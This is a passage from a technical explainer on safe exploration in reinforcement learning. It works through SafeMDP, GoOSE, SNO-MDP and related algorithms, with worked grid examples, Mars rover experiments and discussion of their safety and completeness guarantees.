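penalty(s, a) = Σ E[ max(0, p(s′) − P(s′)) ], summed over the next states s′,

where P(s′) is the unknown probability of moving to s′ and p(s′) is its average under the belief. In the hollow, the penalty is 0.32 per attempt, so v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, or v = 0.6. The true value is 0.8, so this doubles the estimated chance of failure, but it never makes a policy look safer than it is.

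The algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the highest v in every state. It then finds the exploration policy expected to reveal the most, among those whose penalised probability of return is at least 1 − δ. The agent takes one step, updates its belief and repeats both calculations.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to five degrees.

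| Required probability of return | Reduction in map uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so the constraint helped exploration here. A 98% safety requirement based on the averaged model, without the penalty, worked as poorly as no requirement.

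The rover with the 70% safety requirement learned by far the most, but few operators would accept a 30% chance of losing a rover. The algorithm also treats the rover's current state as home each time it replans, so the required probability applies to each plan rather than to the whole expedition, and small risks could add up over 15,000 steps. At 5.9 seconds per step, planning alone would take about 24 hours. SafeMDP avoids the large optimisation problem by assuming T is known and deterministic, which lets it check safety and movement separately.

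### What the agent has to know in advance

The plane can't find out by trial and error whether C is a mistake. Two worlds could differ only at D, where the plane passes through in one and crashes in the other. If its readings at A and B have the same distribution in both worlds, it can't tell from them which world it is in. Any rule that sends it to C in the world where it passes through is just as likely to do so in the world where it crashes. As *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes, random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable, which is too late if the step can't be reversed.

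To do better, the agent needs an assumption that links the states it has visited to those it hasn't. For q, a Lipschitz constant or norm bound provides that link. Without one, the agent could know B perfectly and still know nothing about C. As in the stateless setting, the agent needs a safe seed to start from. In an MDP, safe paths must also connect the states in the seed, or the agent could get stuck before it learns anything.

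More recent methods still need this knowledge. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a much faster estimator but still assumes a safe seed, a known Lipschitz constant and known transitions. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) allows unknown, random transitions but uses analogies between state-action pairs to predict what untried actions will do.

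The problem also arises without safety thresholds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no clue which is which, so it can only guess. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, any rule for choosing has an expected loss of at least n/2 over n steps in some version of the problem. In the paper's solution, the agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under certain conditions, the average loss relative to the mentor and the rate of requests both provably shrink to zero.

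Refusing every unfamiliar action can also fail. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always abstain for a reward of 0. If every situation it meets is far from anything known to be good, acting could bring either a steady reward of 1 or a catastrophic loss. An agent that always abstains avoids the catastrophe but may forgo a reward of 1 in every round. Liaw and Plaut prove that, in this case, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss, including forgone reward, approaches zero.

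*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), has a starker result about agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in any computable environment. If near-maximal reward forever is impossible, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they count as incapacitation. "Optimal" means optimal from the agent's current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap still qualifies if it acts as well as it can from there. The theorem doesn't cover agents like SafeMDP, which settle for the best they can find within a safely reachable region.

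### When the problem disappears

If the operator can reset the plane by lifting it out of C and putting it back at A, the agent can take a reading at C without visiting D. A reset to A doesn't help with E, because the plane still has to get there. If the operator can place the plane in any certified state, both problems disappear and the setting is stateless again. Methods that tune a robot's controller use resets between trials for this reason. But a reset can't undo damage, so each trial still has to be safe.

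Reversible moves can also solve the problem. If every link in the five-state example worked in both directions, the plane could return from C through B to A and go directly to E, without certifying D. But reversibility is not enough if the certified states are not connected. Without the link between A and E, the only way to E would again be through D.

When moves are reversible and the agent can travel between any two certified states without leaving the certified set, it can safely choose any of those states as its next target, but getting there still uses time or other resources.

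## How is safe Bayesian optimisation extended to a Markov decision process?

SafeOpt certifies an input as safe and then queries it without having to travel to it. In 2016, Turchetta and colleagues introduced SafeMDP, which keeps SafeOpt's certificates and adds two checks on the agent's movements. They claim the first proof that an agent can explore everything it can safely reach in an MDP without breaking a safety constraint.

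The MDP has finitely many states and a deterministic transition function T, which the agent knows. The agent does not know q, and it must keep q ≥ h in every state it passes through. It can take a noisy measurement of q in its current state.

In SafeMDP, the agent's only goal is to find out which states it can safely visit. An agent in an ordinary MDP accumulates reward as it moves, but SafeMDP replaces the reward with q. A state with q far above the threshold is worth no more than one just above it. An operator who wants the rover to reach a particular rock has to plan that trip separately.

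The requirement to know T is easier to meet because some uncertainty about movement can go into q instead. For example, a rover's operator may not know which slopes are too steep to climb. Turchetta and colleagues give the rover a movement model in which Mars is flat and every move succeeds, and they treat an attempt to climb a steep slope as a safety violation. The model is wrong about those slopes, but this does no harm if the rover never attempts them. This approach does not work for a rover that might slide sideways into a different square, because the flat model would then be wrong about moves the rover does make.

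### Three conditions for a new state

The permitted set P contains the states that the agent may currently visit. At the start, P is the safe seed P₀. The agent must be able to travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed, which is trivially true if the seed is a single state.

To define the best result an agent could hope for, suppose it can learn q to within ε in any permitted state. Three operators then determine which states it can add.

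Safe_ε(P) contains the states that the agent can certify from P. It is the same rule as in SafeOpt, with d as the distance between states and L as the Lipschitz constant:

Safe_ε(P) = P ∪ { s : q(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in P }

Reach(P) contains the states that the agent can get to from P in one move:

Reach(P) = P ∪ { s : s = T(s′, a) for some s′ in P and some action a }

Return(S, P) contains the states from which the agent can get back to P, in any number of moves, without leaving S on the way. The computation starts with P and repeatedly adds the states in S that have an action leading into the current set, until there are none left to add.

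A state has to pass all three tests, so one round of expansion gives the intersection

R_ε(P) = Safe_ε(P) ∩ Reach(P) ∩ Return(Safe_ε(P), P).

Repeating this until the set stops growing gives the safely reachable region, written R̄_ε(P₀).

The rule needs only single moves outward because repetition covers longer journeys, with each new state becoming a starting point for the next round. It allows return paths of any length because several new states may depend on one another for a way back. In the five-state example from the previous section, the plane can fly from B to C, but its only way back from C is through D. If the rule required a direct link from C to a permitted state, neither C nor D could be permitted first, because the only link into D is from C. With return paths of any length, the agent can permit C as soon as it has certified D.

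### The algorithm, step by step

The agent does not know q to within ε from the start, so SafeMDP works with the confidence bounds l and u. It keeps the tightest bounds seen so far, as described earlier for GoOSE, so neither the certified set nor the permitted set ever shrinks. Each round has six steps:

1. Certify. Let S be all states s with l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some permitted state s′.
2. Intersect. The new permitted set contains the states in S that are also in Reach(P) and Return(S, P), where P is the old permitted set.
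3. Find the expanders. These are the permitted states s with u(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ outside S.
4. Choose the expander with the widest interval u − l.
5. Travel there by the shortest path through certified states. The algorithm finds it with Dijkstra's method, a standard way of computing shortest paths in a graph.
6. Measure q on arrival and update the Gaussian process.

The run ends when there are no expanders left or when the widest interval among them is at most ε.

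A seed state starts with a lower bound of at least h, which is all the operator has promised. A bound of exactly h leaves no margin for certifying any state further away. Unless the model's prior gives a higher bound, the permitted set cannot grow until after the first measurement.

Steps 1 and 3 do not use the map of moves. A state counts as an expander if a good result there could certify any new state, even one the agent cannot reach. This is partly deliberate, since a newly certified state might complete a return path for another state. But the agent can also take measurements to certify states it will never visit.

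The agent knows where each move leads, so computing Return(S, P) takes only a backward search through the graph. The search only has to check whether the agent has certified each state, so it involves nothing like the 3SAT problem that Moldovan and Abbeel faced.

### The five-state example

The links in the example run from A to B, from B to A and C, from C to D, from D to A and E, and from E to A. Let h = 0 and L = 0.5. The states lie on a line in the order E, A, B, C, D, with neighbours one unit apart. These distances describe how similar q is in two states but do not limit the moves, so the plane can still fly straight from D to A.

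Suppose the permitted set is A and B, with bounds on q of 0.6 to 0.9 at A and 0.7 to 1.6 at B. The lower bound at A certifies E, since 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The lower bound at B certifies C, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. It can't certify D, which is two units away, because 0.7 − 1.0 is negative. The three sets are then:

- certified: A, B, C and E;
- reachable in one move: A, B and C;
- returnable through certified states: A, B and E.

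Only A and B are in all three. C is missing from the returnable states, and E from the reachable ones.

D is the only state still to certify. An optimistic result at B would leave a margin of 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 at D, but at A even the upper bound of 0.9 is too low to certify a state three units away, so B is the only expander. The agent flies to B and takes a measurement, which narrows the interval there to between 1.05 and 1.35. The margin at D is now 1.05 − 1.0 = 0.05, which is just enough to certify it.

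All five states are now certified, and all five are returnable. The permitted set grows by one state per update:

| Update | Permitted before | Reachable in one move | Permitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E |

After the first update, the agent may visit C, although its only way home crosses D, which is not yet in the permitted set. This is safe because D is certified, but step 5 must then allow paths through all certified states. The paper's pseudocode and proof allow these paths, but its written description of the step restricts the path to permitted states. An agent following that description would be stuck at C.

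The stopping rule can also end the run too early. The pseudocode performs one update per measurement and stops when there are no expanders. Once all five states are certified, no expanders remain, so a literal implementation would stop after update 1 and never permit D or E, even though updates 2 and 3 use no new data and only follow the map. Repeating step 2 until the permitted set stops growing fixes this without adding risk. The proof is unaffected because it allows the updates to continue.

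### What SafeMDP guarantees

The theorem by Turchetta and colleagues has two parts, which hold with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant, a norm bound B on q, bounded measurement noise and a connected seed.

The first part is about safety. Every state on the agent's path satisfies q ≥ h, including those it only crosses on the way to a measurement.

The other part is about completeness. After some number of measurements that is at most t, the permitted set P satisfies

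R̄_ε(P₀) ⊆ P ⊆ R̄₀(P₀).

So the agent finds every state that it could certify and visit with knowledge of q to within ε, and it never goes beyond what perfect knowledge of the permitted states would allow. In the report's notation, t is the smallest whole number for which

t / (β²γ) ≥ c · N / ε², with c = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ).

This is almost the same condition as for SafeOpt, and each quantity in it has a clear role:

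- N is the number of states in R̄₀(P₀), which limits how many times the permitted set can grow.
- ε is the accuracy. Halving it makes the right-hand side four times as large.
- c depends on the noise variance λ. It is 1.7 for λ = 0.01 and 11.5 for λ = 1, so noisier measurements require more repetition.
- γ is the information capacity for t measurements, which is larger if q can change quickly between neighbouring states.
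- β sets the width of the confidence bounds, and it grows with the norm bound B and with the demand for a smaller δ.

With finitely many states, γ eventually grows only logarithmically, and so does β², apart from some extra logarithmic factors. The left-hand side therefore keeps rising, so some t always meets the condition.

The bound is very loose, though. For five states with uncorrelated values, prior variance 1, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 128,000 measurements, even with β at only 2, much less than the theorem requires. Sixteen measurements in each state, or 80 in total, would make every interval narrower than 0.1. The theorem proves that exploration finishes, but it can't be used to estimate how long a real rover would need.

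It also counts measurements rather than moves. A shortest path never visits the same state twice, so the trip to each measurement takes fewer moves than there are certified states, but on a large map that can still be thousands of moves.

The choice of ε can matter more than in the stateless setting. Suppose the true value of q is 0.8 at A and 1.2 at B. With ε = 0.2, the margin at D is 1.2 − 0.2 − 1.0 = 0, so D is certifiable and the safely reachable region contains all five states. With ε = 0.25, the margin is −0.05 and the region shrinks to A and B, even though the agent can still certify C and E. An operator without movement limits could keep querying C and E, and might certify D from a good reading at C.

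### Why the proof works

The safety argument depends on the true q lying between l and u in every state and at every time. With the theorem's choice of β, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the argument follows deterministically from this condition.

If the bounds hold, every certified state is safe because, as in SafeOpt, q can't fall by more than L · d(s, s′) between two states. The agent can always travel through certified states alone. A state was added to the permitted set only if the agent could reach it from an earlier permitted state and return through certified states to an earlier permitted state. Repeating this argument back to the seed gives certified paths from the seed to every permitted state and from every permitted state to the seed. The seed is connected, so a certified path exists between any two permitted states, and step 5 always finds one.

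The risk therefore doesn't build up as the agent moves. In the icy bridge example, each crossing carried a new 1% risk, so 70 crossings were much more dangerous than one. Under SafeMDP's assumptions, whether a state is safe never changes. If the bounds are right, the agent can fly through D any number of times without added risk, but if D was wrongly certified as safe, the first flight breaks the constraint.

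Like SafeOpt's proof, the argument for completeness divides the run into stages, each lasting until the permitted set grows. After enough measurements within a stage, every expander's interval is no wider than ε.

Suppose some state in R̄_ε(P₀) is still not permitted at that point. Then at least one such state is a single round of expansion away from P. An agent that knew q to within ε could certify this state and the states on its return path. SafeMDP certifies them too, because the lower bound l is at least q − ε where the interval is at most ε wide. The new state also passes the movement tests, so SafeMDP must add it to the permitted set, which contradicts the assumption that the set had stopped growing. Each stage therefore either adds at least one state or completes the region, as in SafeOpt.

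Since l is never above q, the algorithm certifies only what it would certify with perfect knowledge of the permitted states. P therefore stays inside R̄₀(P₀).

Much of this reasoning depends on the Lipschitz constant L. A conference reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper doubted that anyone would know L in a real problem, and pointed out that a value high enough to be safe would slow exploration. The reviewer also noted that some safety functions jump, as when a robot hits an obstacle, so no finite L fits them. But judging whether an unvisited state is safe requires some assumption that links it to visited states.

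### When safety depends on the action

So far, q has depended only on the state, but for a rover on a slope, safety also depends on the move. If square X is on the rim of a crater and the neighbouring square Y is one metre lower, the rover can safely drive from X down to Y but could be damaged trying to climb from Y to X. Neither square is dangerous in itself, so assigning each square a value of q can't describe this danger.

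Turchetta and colleagues solve this by adding a state for each action. If the agent takes action a in state s, it first enters an *action-state* sₐ, whose only exit leads to the original destination, T(s, a). The value of q at sₐ is the safety of taking action a in state s. SafeMDP runs unchanged on the enlarged graph.

At the crater, the graph now has one action-state for driving down from X to Y and another for climbing from Y to X. The agent can certify the descent, but the climb is unsafe. Entering the action-state for the descent commits the rover to arriving at Y, so the return test requires a certified route out of the crater before the rover leaves X. The rover may drive in only if the crater has a gentle ramp on its far side and the agent has certified every move along it.

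Adding action-states makes the graph larger. A map with 8,400 squares and four directions of travel gains about 33,000 of them. A new square also takes two updates to join the permitted set instead of one, because its action-state has to join first.

### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, using elevation data from a camera in orbit. They divided the area into squares one metre wide. At each step, the simulated rover could move up, down, left or right.

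They based the rover on the Mars Science Laboratory mission, whose rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and travel 20 metres before it can receive new instructions. The delay is a reason to want autonomous exploration. For a move from s to s′, with H as the height of a square, the safety function and threshold were

q = H(s) − H(s′) and h = −tan(25°) ≈ −0.47 metres.

The rover could therefore climb at most 0.47 metres per move. At 30 degrees the limit would be 0.58 metres, so the stricter threshold leaves a margin of 11 centimetres. Any downhill move meets the threshold, however steep, so only the return test can keep the rover out of a crater.

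The Gaussian process modelled the heights and not q itself. Since q is the difference between two heights, its mean and variance follow from theirs:

mean of q = μ(s) − μ(s′)

variance of q = σ²(s) + σ²(s′) − 2 Cov[H(s), H(s′)]

The model used a Matérn kernel with a length scale of 14.5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres for each height and a noise standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres. Because neighbouring heights are correlated, the standard deviation of the difference between them is only 0.89 metres before any readings, but this is still too large to certify that a move is within the 0.47-metre limit. One reading in each of the two squares reduces it to about 0.11 metres, which is enough to certify a nearly level move.

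The rover started on fairly flat ground at the top of the map, with a hill it couldn't climb in the top right corner and a crater it couldn't leave in the bottom right. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. It used measurements efficiently, taking one for every 16 squares on the map. The rover explored the ground around the crater without entering it, but left out some safe moves near the rim because it needed more data to certify them.

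The four baselines all did much worse:

| Method | How it chose where to go | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No expanders | most uncertain permitted move | safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return test | expanders among the certified moves | quickly got stuck |
| No safety test | most uncertain move anywhere on the map | crossed the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random | any move, at random | attempted an unsafe move after exploring for a while |

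The version without expanders had the same safety checks as SafeMDP, so the difference in explored area comes from the choice of what to measure. Without expanders, the rover can choose to measure an uncertain move in the middle of familiar ground even if the measurement would not certify anything new as safe.

As the previous section described, the rover without a return test got stuck although all its moves were safe, and the rover without a safety test relied on the flat movement model. The return test is therefore only as reliable as the certificates it uses. The random rover ignored safety and did not get through the run by luck, which shows that the terrain was dangerous enough to make the comparison meaningful. Its failure does not show what any single part of the algorithm contributes.

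These comparisons are good evidence that SafeMDP needs all its parts, but they come from one stretch of terrain and don't show that it beats other methods for safe exploration. Two of the reviewers of Turchetta and colleagues' paper complained that it had no comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, even though Turchetta and colleagues had borrowed the Mars task from them and claimed that SafeMDP needed less computation. The published results of the two papers don't show which algorithm is better, because Moldovan and Abbeel used squares 20 metres wide and a rover that could climb only five degrees.

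The implementation was also less conservative than the theorem. It certified moves directly from the Gaussian process bounds, using L only to find expanders, and it replaced the theorem's β with a much smaller constant. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the model's settings to get a rover that was both safe and able to explore, which they attributed to the map's one-metre resolution. A reviewer asked how an operator could choose the length scale and noise level when the heights are unknown. An operator can easily try several values on a simulated map and keep one that works, but on Mars the first bad choice might destroy the rover.

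## Must an agent explore everything that is safe before it pursues its goal?

No, and an agent that explores everything safe first can waste most of its measurements. If a rover's operator wants a sample from one rock, the rover only has to certify a route to the rock and back. SafeMDP would certify the whole safely reachable region, because it measures the most uncertain expander regardless of where the rock is. In a safe region of 100 by 100 squares, a straight route across covers only 100 of the 10,000 states.

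The problem is harder when the agent doesn't know where the reward is. It can spend its time collecting reward it has already found, learning the reward in other permitted states, or enlarging the permitted set. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a three-way trade-off. A rover can record both reward and safety wherever it stands, but the best place to learn about one may be a poor place to learn about the other. Enlarging the permitted set is useful only if the new states offer more reward than the old ones, or lead to states that do.

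### Optimistic and pessimistic safe sets

To explore selectively, an agent has to know which states it may visit now and which it might be able to visit later. The *pessimistic safe set* contains the states it may visit now, and is the same as SafeMDP's permitted set. The *optimistic safe set* contains the states that could still be added to the pessimistic set if the unknown values of q turn out to be as high as their upper bounds.

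For their 2019 algorithm GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues build both sets outward from the permitted states. They add a state x if some state z already in the set satisfies

- l(z) − L · d(x, z) ≥ h, for the pessimistic set;
- u(z) − L · d(x, z) − ε ≥ h, for the optimistic set.

The agent must also be able to reach x and return from it through the same set. The expansion repeats until the set stops growing. As before, ε is the accuracy to which the agent can learn q.

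Suppose a rover stands on square 5 in a row of nine squares and can stay or move one square per step. Let h = 0, L = 0.5 per square and ε = 0.1. For simplicity, the rover already knows the rewards.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on q | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Upper bound on q | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
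| Reward per step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The pessimistic set is squares 4, 5 and 6, and the optimistic set is the whole row. For example, the upper bound at square 6 is high enough to add square 7, and the upper bound at square 7 is then high enough to add squares 8 and 9.

SafeMDP has two expanders here, squares 4 and 6. Square 4 has the wider interval, so SafeMDP measures there first, even though that side has no reward.

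### Weighing two plans against each other

The 2018 algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, solves two planning problems at every step. One treats all uncertain states as safe and gives an optimistic value Ĵ. The other treats them as unsafe and gives a pessimistic value J̄. Both add a bonus for visiting states whose reward is poorly known. The agent then moves to the permitted state with the highest

ηĴ + (1 − η)J̄,

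where η is a weight between 0 and 1. This is the same as adding η(Ĵ − J̄) to the pessimistic value, so the agent explores only where the answer to a safety question could change how much reward it collects.

In the example, suppose a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. From square 5, the two best moves are:

| Move | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Average (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
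| Stay on square 5 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 20.1 |
| Move to square 6 | 9.0 | 32.4 | 20.7 |

The rover moves to square 6 and, by the same comparison, stays there and measures until it can certify square 7. If η were below about 0.31, it would stay on square 5.

The rule can also leave the rover waiting forever. Suppose q is 0.4 at square 6 and positive at square 7. Certifying square 7 requires a lower bound of 0.5 at square 6, but a valid lower bound there can't exceed 0.4. Wachi and colleagues count a state as uncertain until the agent has shown it to be unsafe, so square 7, which is safe, stays uncertain. The optimistic plan therefore continues to include the reward beyond square 7, and the rover stays on square 6 and earns nothing. GoOSE avoids this by removing square 7 from its optimistic set once the upper bound at square 6 falls below 0.6.

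The paper's theorem does not rule out such a failure. It shows that, after enough steps, the computed mixture of the two values is close to the ideal mixture. It doesn't show that following this mixture leads to nearly the best reward, or that the agent finds every useful safe state. Wachi and colleagues call the theorem an asymptotic consistency result and leave finite-time rates to future work.

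The algorithm was tested on 100 random grids of 30 by 30 squares and on two Mars maps. The grid results are shares of the reward earned by an agent that knows everything, while the Mars results are total rewards.

| Method | Random grids | Mars, 40 × 30 m | Mars, 1.75 × 1.75 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 | 5 | 0 |
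| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known | 1.000 | 63 | 458 |

SafeExpOpt-MDP did best while exploring the least, covering 7.4% of the random grids against 10.6% for SafeMDP. But the differences on the grids are small compared with the variation between grids, and SafeMDP was not designed to collect reward. On the larger Mars map, finding the reward was a bigger difficulty than safety. Knowing every safe state in advance would have raised the reward only from 67 to 78, whereas also knowing where the reward was would have raised it to 458. The rover spent its early steps wandering at random over safe ground that had no reward.

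### Safety first, then reward

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) separates learning what is safe from pursuing reward, as StageOpt does in the stateless setting. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set as SafeMDP does, recording rewards along the way. It then fixes the safe set and plans within it, using the upper confidence bound on each state's reward. With the set fixed, the agent can ignore its uncertainty about safety, so the second phase is an ordinary reward-learning problem.

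This separation makes a stronger guarantee possible. With high probability, the agent never violates the constraint, and for all but t\* steps its policy is nearly as good as the best policy in the safely reachable region. The condition on t\* is the one for SafeMDP with an extra factor D:

t\* / (β²γ) ≥ C · N · D / ε²

D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, so the bound is on steps, not just measurements. In the five-state example D is 4, so the earlier figure of 128,000 measurements becomes more than 500,000 steps. The theorem does not cover the reward lost during those steps.

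Wachi and Sui added a stopping test called ES² to shorten the first phase. The agent plans over the whole optimistic set, assuming the lowest plausible reward in permitted states and the highest everywhere else. If the plan still never leaves the permitted set, the agent stops exploring. In the row of squares, the plan leads to square 8, so exploration continues. If the reward at square 8 could be at most 1, the plan would stay on square 5 and exploration would end.

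Wachi and Sui prove that the agent is still near-optimal with this test, but after exploration stops, the agent optimises only over the states that the test's plan leads to, so it can miss a large reward. Suppose the reward at square 4 could be anything from 0 to 5, and no uncertified square could have a reward above 1. The plan counts the reward at square 4 as 0 and leads to square 5 from everywhere. The agent would then never visit square 4 in the second phase, even if the reward there were 5. The theorem's error margin is larger when exploration stops sooner, so the theorem may still hold despite such a loss. Optimising over all permitted states would let the agent try square 4.

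A second test, P-ES², also takes into account the probability that each state is safe. It has no near-optimality guarantee, and the example shows how it can stop exploration too soon. If the bounds in the table extend two standard deviations on each side, square 7 has a 92% chance of being safe and square 8 an 80% chance. P-ES² applies these probabilities on every step, as if the rover took a new 20% risk each time it stayed on square 8. The value of staying on square 8 therefore falls from 40 to 11.3, and the value of going there from square 5 falls to 8.5. Staying on square 5 is worth 10, so exploration stops. But the safety of square 8 doesn't change between visits, and counting each risk only once would put the value of the trip at about 24.

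In practice, both tests helped a great deal. On a 40-by-30-square Mars map with a random smooth reward, Wachi and Sui measured the reward collected over the whole run, as a share of what an agent with full knowledge would earn:

| Method | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

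No method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, SNO-MDP spent so much of the run exploring that it earned less than SafeExpOpt-MDP, even though only SNO-MDP has a near-optimality guarantee. On random 20-by-20 grids, however, SNO-MDP reached the optimal reward once it entered its second phase, while SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck at a local optimum.

### GoOSE: let the goal decide what to explore

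GoOSE leaves the pursuit of reward to an outside method, which Turchetta and colleagues call the oracle. It can be any algorithm that proposes inputs or states without regard to safety, such as the upper-confidence-bound rule. GoOSE only settles whether each proposal is safe:

1. The oracle proposes a target x\* from the optimistic set.
2. If x\* is in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there, measures f and reports the result to the oracle.
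3. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states in the optimistic set by how useful they would be for reaching x\*. It takes the highest-ranked ones that a measurement in the pessimistic set could certify directly.
4. Among the permitted states that could provide this certificate, the agent measures q at the most uncertain one. It skips states where the interval is already no wider than ε.
5. GoOSE updates both sets. If x\* has dropped out of the optimistic set, the oracle has to propose another target. Otherwise, GoOSE returns to step 2.

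In the row of squares, suppose the oracle proposes square 8. No permitted square could certify it directly, since even the upper bound of 0.9 at square 6 is less than the 1.0 required at a distance of two squares. But a good reading at square 6 could certify square 7, so the rover measures at square 6. If this narrows the interval to between 0.65 and 0.85, square 7 joins the pessimistic set and the rover measures at square 7 next. A lower bound of 0.55 there would then certify square 8. The rover reaches its goal without measuring at square 4.

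If the upper bound at square 7 fell to 0.55 instead, square 8 would leave the optimistic set, because 0.55 − 0.5 − 0.1 is negative. Square 8 might still be safe, but the rover could not confirm this to the required accuracy, so GoOSE would stop taking measurements to check it.

The user chooses the ranking in step 3. Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking states by their minimum path cost to x\* through the optimistic set. If every state has the same rank, GoOSE explores the same way SafeMDP does.

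### Expanding to the limit

SafeMDP permits new states one move at a time, even when it already has the data to permit more. If m states form a chain and the lower bound at each is enough to certify the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 updates to permit them all. GoOSE repeats the expansion until it adds no new states, so it permits the whole chain in one update. In the five-state example, GoOSE would permit C, D and E immediately after the reading at B.

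Another reason to expand the optimistic set repeatedly is that GoOSE rebuilds it from the permitted states after each measurement. A single round of expansion would leave out most distant targets, so the oracle could never propose them.

Implementing GoOSE requires care with the reachability test, because the formal definition in the paper's appendix allows the outward path to cross any state, certified or not. Read literally, that definition would admit E in the five-state example before D is certified. The main text excludes states that can be reached only through uncertified ones, and repeating SafeMDP's test one move at a time also excludes them.

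### What GoOSE guarantees

GoOSE's theorem makes the same assumptions as SafeMDP's and gives the same safety guarantee. Within the same limit on measurements of q, the two sets also satisfy

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ optimistic set ⊆ pessimistic set ⊆ R̄₀(S₀),

where S₀ is the safe seed. By then, everything the oracle can propose is something the agent may visit. This holds for any ranking, so a poor ranking can waste measurements but can't make the agent unsafe or prevent it from finishing. GoOSE uses the full number of measurements only if the oracle's proposals require it.

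As a corollary, if the oracle is deterministic given its data, GoOSE evaluates the same targets the oracle would have chosen if it had known a certain fixed set S from the start, where S lies between R̄_ε(S₀) and R̄₀(S₀). An oracle whose average regret on S shrinks to zero therefore keeps this property under GoOSE, apart from the extra measurements of q, which stay within the theorem's limit.

The reasoning is clearest for an oracle that picks the candidate with the highest score, because that candidate still has the highest score after others are removed. An oracle that always proposes the middle of the available range is also deterministic, but its choice could change when other candidates are removed. Thompson sampling isn't deterministic unless its random draws are fixed in advance. The corollary also leaves out travel, which can use more of a rover's resources than anything else.

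### How much does GoOSE save?

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP and the 2018 method on the task of finding a safe path to a given goal. They used 16 locations on Mars, with square maps of 100 to 150 squares per side, and four pairs of start and goal on each. The table gives averages (geometric means) relative to SafeMDP:

| Measure | GoOSE | 2018 method |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed to find the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
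| Exploration cost | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

If each iteration takes one sample, GoOSE uses about 11% of SafeMDP's total computing time, and the 2018 method, which has to solve two planning problems at every step, uses about twice as much as SafeMDP.

The 2018 method's exploration cost is about one-eighteenth of GoOSE's because it accounts for movement when planning. GoOSE sends the agent to the most informative useful state, however far away it is. The 2018 method could therefore be the better choice for a rover that uses most of its energy driving, but it may never find a path even when one exists. GoOSE eventually finds the shortest path within the region it can certify. Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking distant states lower, which would leave the guarantee intact, but they did not test how much travel this would save.

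SafeMDP can't take a goal into account, so these results mainly measure the benefit of using a goal. The experiment also gave the methods a good model of each site, fitted to 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations. In practice, such measurements might come from satellite images.

On 800 artificial grids, with sides of 20 to 90 squares, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE. The 2018 method again had the lowest exploration cost but took much longer to compute each step.

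In the stateless setting, GoOSE with the upper-confidence-bound rule as its oracle reduced average regret faster than SafeOpt or StageOpt, in tests on 40 random functions of one variable and ten of two. The advantage was larger with two variables, where the safe set has a longer boundary for the other methods to explore. However, the objective was also the safety function, so the inputs at the boundary were the worst in the safe set and exploring them added especially high regret. GoOSE's advantage could be smaller when the objective f and the safety function q are different.

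### Later work

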